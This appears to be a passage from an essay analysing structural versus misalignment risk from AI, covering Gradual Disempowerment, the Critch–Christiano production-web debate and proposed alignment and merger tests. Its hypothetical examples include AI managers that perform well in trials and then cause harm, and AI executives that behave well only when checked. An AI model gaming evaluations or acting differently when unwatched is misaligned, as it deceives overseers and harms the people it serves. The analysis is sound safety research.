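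*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, covers culture and government as well as the economy. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labor. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently without any sudden takeover.

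This is arguably the causal variant of Goodhart's Law, because the need for workers, which links economic growth to human welfare, disappears. Knowing the variant also does little to settle whether the risk is structural. That depends on why people hand work over to AI and whether anyone could refuse.

Critics often reply that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and act. Kulveit responded in a 2025 follow-up post that such replies tend to leave the hard part to future AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises a different difficulty, which is that delegating work to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. They may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to show separately that people give up authority, that their real influence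 erodes, and that they lose every realistic way to get it back.

### Critch and Christiano on the production web

Critch and Christiano argued about the production web in the comments on Critch's post. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had already commented that the failures looked like ordinary misalignment, because the management software did not serve the firms that used it.

Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would pursue production for its own sake. An aligned company would also automate, join the production web and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then give the proceeds to its shareholders, who could use them to secure food and clean air. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and invest a lot, but not what happens to the wealth afterward. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain the danger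 to its board.

Critch answered that the boards stop checking their AI chief executives. At first, each AI meets regularly with its board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, but the board insists because its rivals are moving faster. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because antitrust law discourages one.

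Christiano said that an AI like this was simply misaligned. It keeps the board satisfied with individual decisions while moving further from what the board wants, and it behaves well only when somebody can check. He considered this a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

Part of the disagreement was about words. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and objected to rounding "almost perfectly aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays 1. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but replied that the systems in the story could do much better for their owners, know this, and don't care.

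Critch also argued that, even without unchecked machines, actors whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to win against actors who want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano thought this effect was real but far too slow to matter. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. A simple model in which the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved gives a smaller loss, about a third. Either way, the 95% saver ends up several thousand times richer, and keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a tiny fraction of that wealth.

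Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny but worried about the early period. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A starts to favor efficiency over those values, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and stop it. A gets ahead, and to keep up, B lets a similar group grow. The people in these groups do not care about preserving humanity, but their AI systems do exactly what they want.

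Christiano asked why people who care only about growth would beat those who care about human welfare and invest for the future. Critch suggested that anyone who wants influence will find it easiest to invest in or copy groups that care only about growth, and that groups with the same simple goal can cooperate more easily. Christiano doubted this, because the firms in the story compete with one another. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose money and eventually lose out to manufacturers that didn't.

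Carl Shulman, who researches AI and long-term risk, thought aligned AI would prevent these scenarios. He argued that a few governments control a large share of the world's economy and already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers warned them honestly, they could force a slowdown, and they would be few enough to negotiate one. He added that competition is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Critch still put the chance that two or more cultures race each other to human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Both figures are personal estimates that he did not calculate.

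By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed on more than their argument suggested. Critch wrote that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it required being good at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano said they broadly agreed, though he still thought alignment research was the easier way to make progress.

Christiano is more convincing about whether the unchecked chief executives are aligned, since a system that serves its owner only under supervision is not doing what its owner wants. But competition still matters, because the boards would not have given up supervision if they had no rivals. His savings calculation assumes that rich actors cannot take what belongs to others. He acknowledged that insecure property rights and war are the most obvious ways this kind of competition could cause harm, so the harm depends largely on whether the law still protects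 people who have fallen behind.

### Two questions that sort cases better

Two questions about what would have happened otherwise separate these cases more clearly than the variants do:

- The alignment test: would the harm remain if every AI did what its owner wanted?
- The merger test: would the harm remain if one owner, with the same aims and the same measure, held all the firms?

All four combinations of answers are possible.

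| Every AI does what its owner wants | One owner holds all the firms | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ends | Harm remains | An AI manager performs well in trials so that its owner will choose it, then leaves a district without food | Better tests and measures for the AI, and limits on its freedom to act |
| Harm remains | Harm ends | Fully informed suppliers overdraw a shared aquifer | Caps, charges or an enforceable agreement between the suppliers |
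| Harm ends | Harm ends | Suppliers stop auditing unreliable AI managers so as to stay in business | Aligned managers, or a rule that every supplier must audit |
| Harm remains | Harm remains | Suppliers make the wells in a neighboring region salty | A measure or a law that covers harm to outsiders |

If aligning the AIs would end the harm but merging the competitors would not, the harm is misalignment in the ordinary sense. Most of Christiano's first scenario fits this description, as long as the owners want what the measures stand for. Restraint helps, and a single owner can practice it without anyone else's agreement.

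A harm is structural if it would persist with every system aligned but end if the competitors merged. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives another hypothetical example, set in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' AI systems overbook in response. Restaurants that are officially full have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system does its job perfectly. Making each system better at its job would probably make things worse. A single owner of all three reservation systems would have much less reason to make phantom bookings.

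The failure in the audit example requires both misalignment and competition. Suppose 100 suppliers each earn 1 unit of profit a year, auditing an AI manager costs 0.1 units, and the ten least profitable suppliers close each year. Unaudited managers slowly lower the quality of the food in ways their owners would forbid if they knew. A supplier that audits earns 0.9 units and is likely to close, so audits disappear even if every owner would prefer that everyone audited. A single owner of all 100 suppliers could pay 10 units a year to audit every manager. If the managers did what their owners wanted without supervision, nobody would need audits.

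In a case like this, the question of whether the harm is misalignment or structural has no useful answer, because aligning the managers would remove all of the harm, and so would a rule that required audits. If we assigned blame by how much of the harm each change would remove, the shares would add up to 200%. The important question is which change is easier to make and more likely to happen.

The two tests also show that Critch gave Christiano two different answers. The boards that drop their checks are in the same position as the suppliers that drop their audits. The people who care only about accumulation have AI systems that do what they want, so the harm is structural and aligning those systems would change nothing. Christiano replied to the first case that the machines are misaligned and to the second that accumulation wins too slowly, so evidence about one reply would not settle the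 other.

When the harm survives both changes, the suppliers may be harming outsiders, as with the salty wells, or they may all be mistaken, as when nobody knows how much water an aquifer holds. Or the owner may want to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that future AI systems that reliably do what people want would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. Critch and Russell's questions about whether the creators expected or intended harm distinguish these possibilities well.

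Prices belong in the same group. Trivedi and colleagues mention research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with one another. These high prices arise from the interaction of several systems, as structural harms do, but a single owner would charge high prices too, and each algorithm earns what its owner wants. The remedy is more competition between the sellers, whereas the remedy for the aquifer is less competition. Calling both harms structural would hide this difference.

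Where *Gradual Disempowerment* belongs in the table depends on who owns the AI systems. If a few people own nearly all of them, the systems could serve their owners perfectly while everyone else loses influence, and a merger would only reduce the number of owners. If ownership is widespread and people hand over control because they fear falling behind, an agreement among the owners could stop it. Kulveit and colleagues may well be right about the mechanism, even though it has no single place in the table.

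### Limits of the two tests

The merger test is a thought experiment, not a recommendation. A real merger would give one owner power over everyone's food and might spread one mistaken model to every supplier. It would also leave the pressures inside an organization in place. A car company without competitors could still threaten to close its self-driving unit, and Uber's engineers might still have switched off the brake. AI agents in *MemeEconomy* also made more harmful choices when they worked alone under threat of elimination.

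A single owner may also fail to notice who is responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that when several teams or levels of management share responsibility, nobody may be answerable for the harm an AI system causes. The same can happen when AI systems start other AI agents. A merger would therefore end the rivalry, but someone inside the merged company would still have to notice how much water it was drawing in total and have the authority to stop it.

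The alignment test depends on what "wanted" means. An owner may tell an AI to maximize profit and approve its quarterly results, yet be horrified by how it made the money. Almost every measured failure survives the test if only the owner's instructions count, but far fewer do if the owner's considered wishes count. Christiano used the second, more demanding meaning when arguing against Critch. Anyone who applies the test should say which meaning they are using.

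Both tests also give answers by degrees, since a change might remove, say, 70% of a harm. According to a footnote in the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a category made up of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, the first-named researcher on the DeepMind paper, wrote in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. This is another reason to be careful with the word. The suppliers that drop their audits are under structural pressure, but a food authority that could have required audits and did not may still deserve blame.

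Finally, the answers can change over time. One owner can limit its own AI today at a small cost. If rivals later appear and the least profitable firms start to close, the same restraint will need a rule that covers all firms and a way to catch those that break it.
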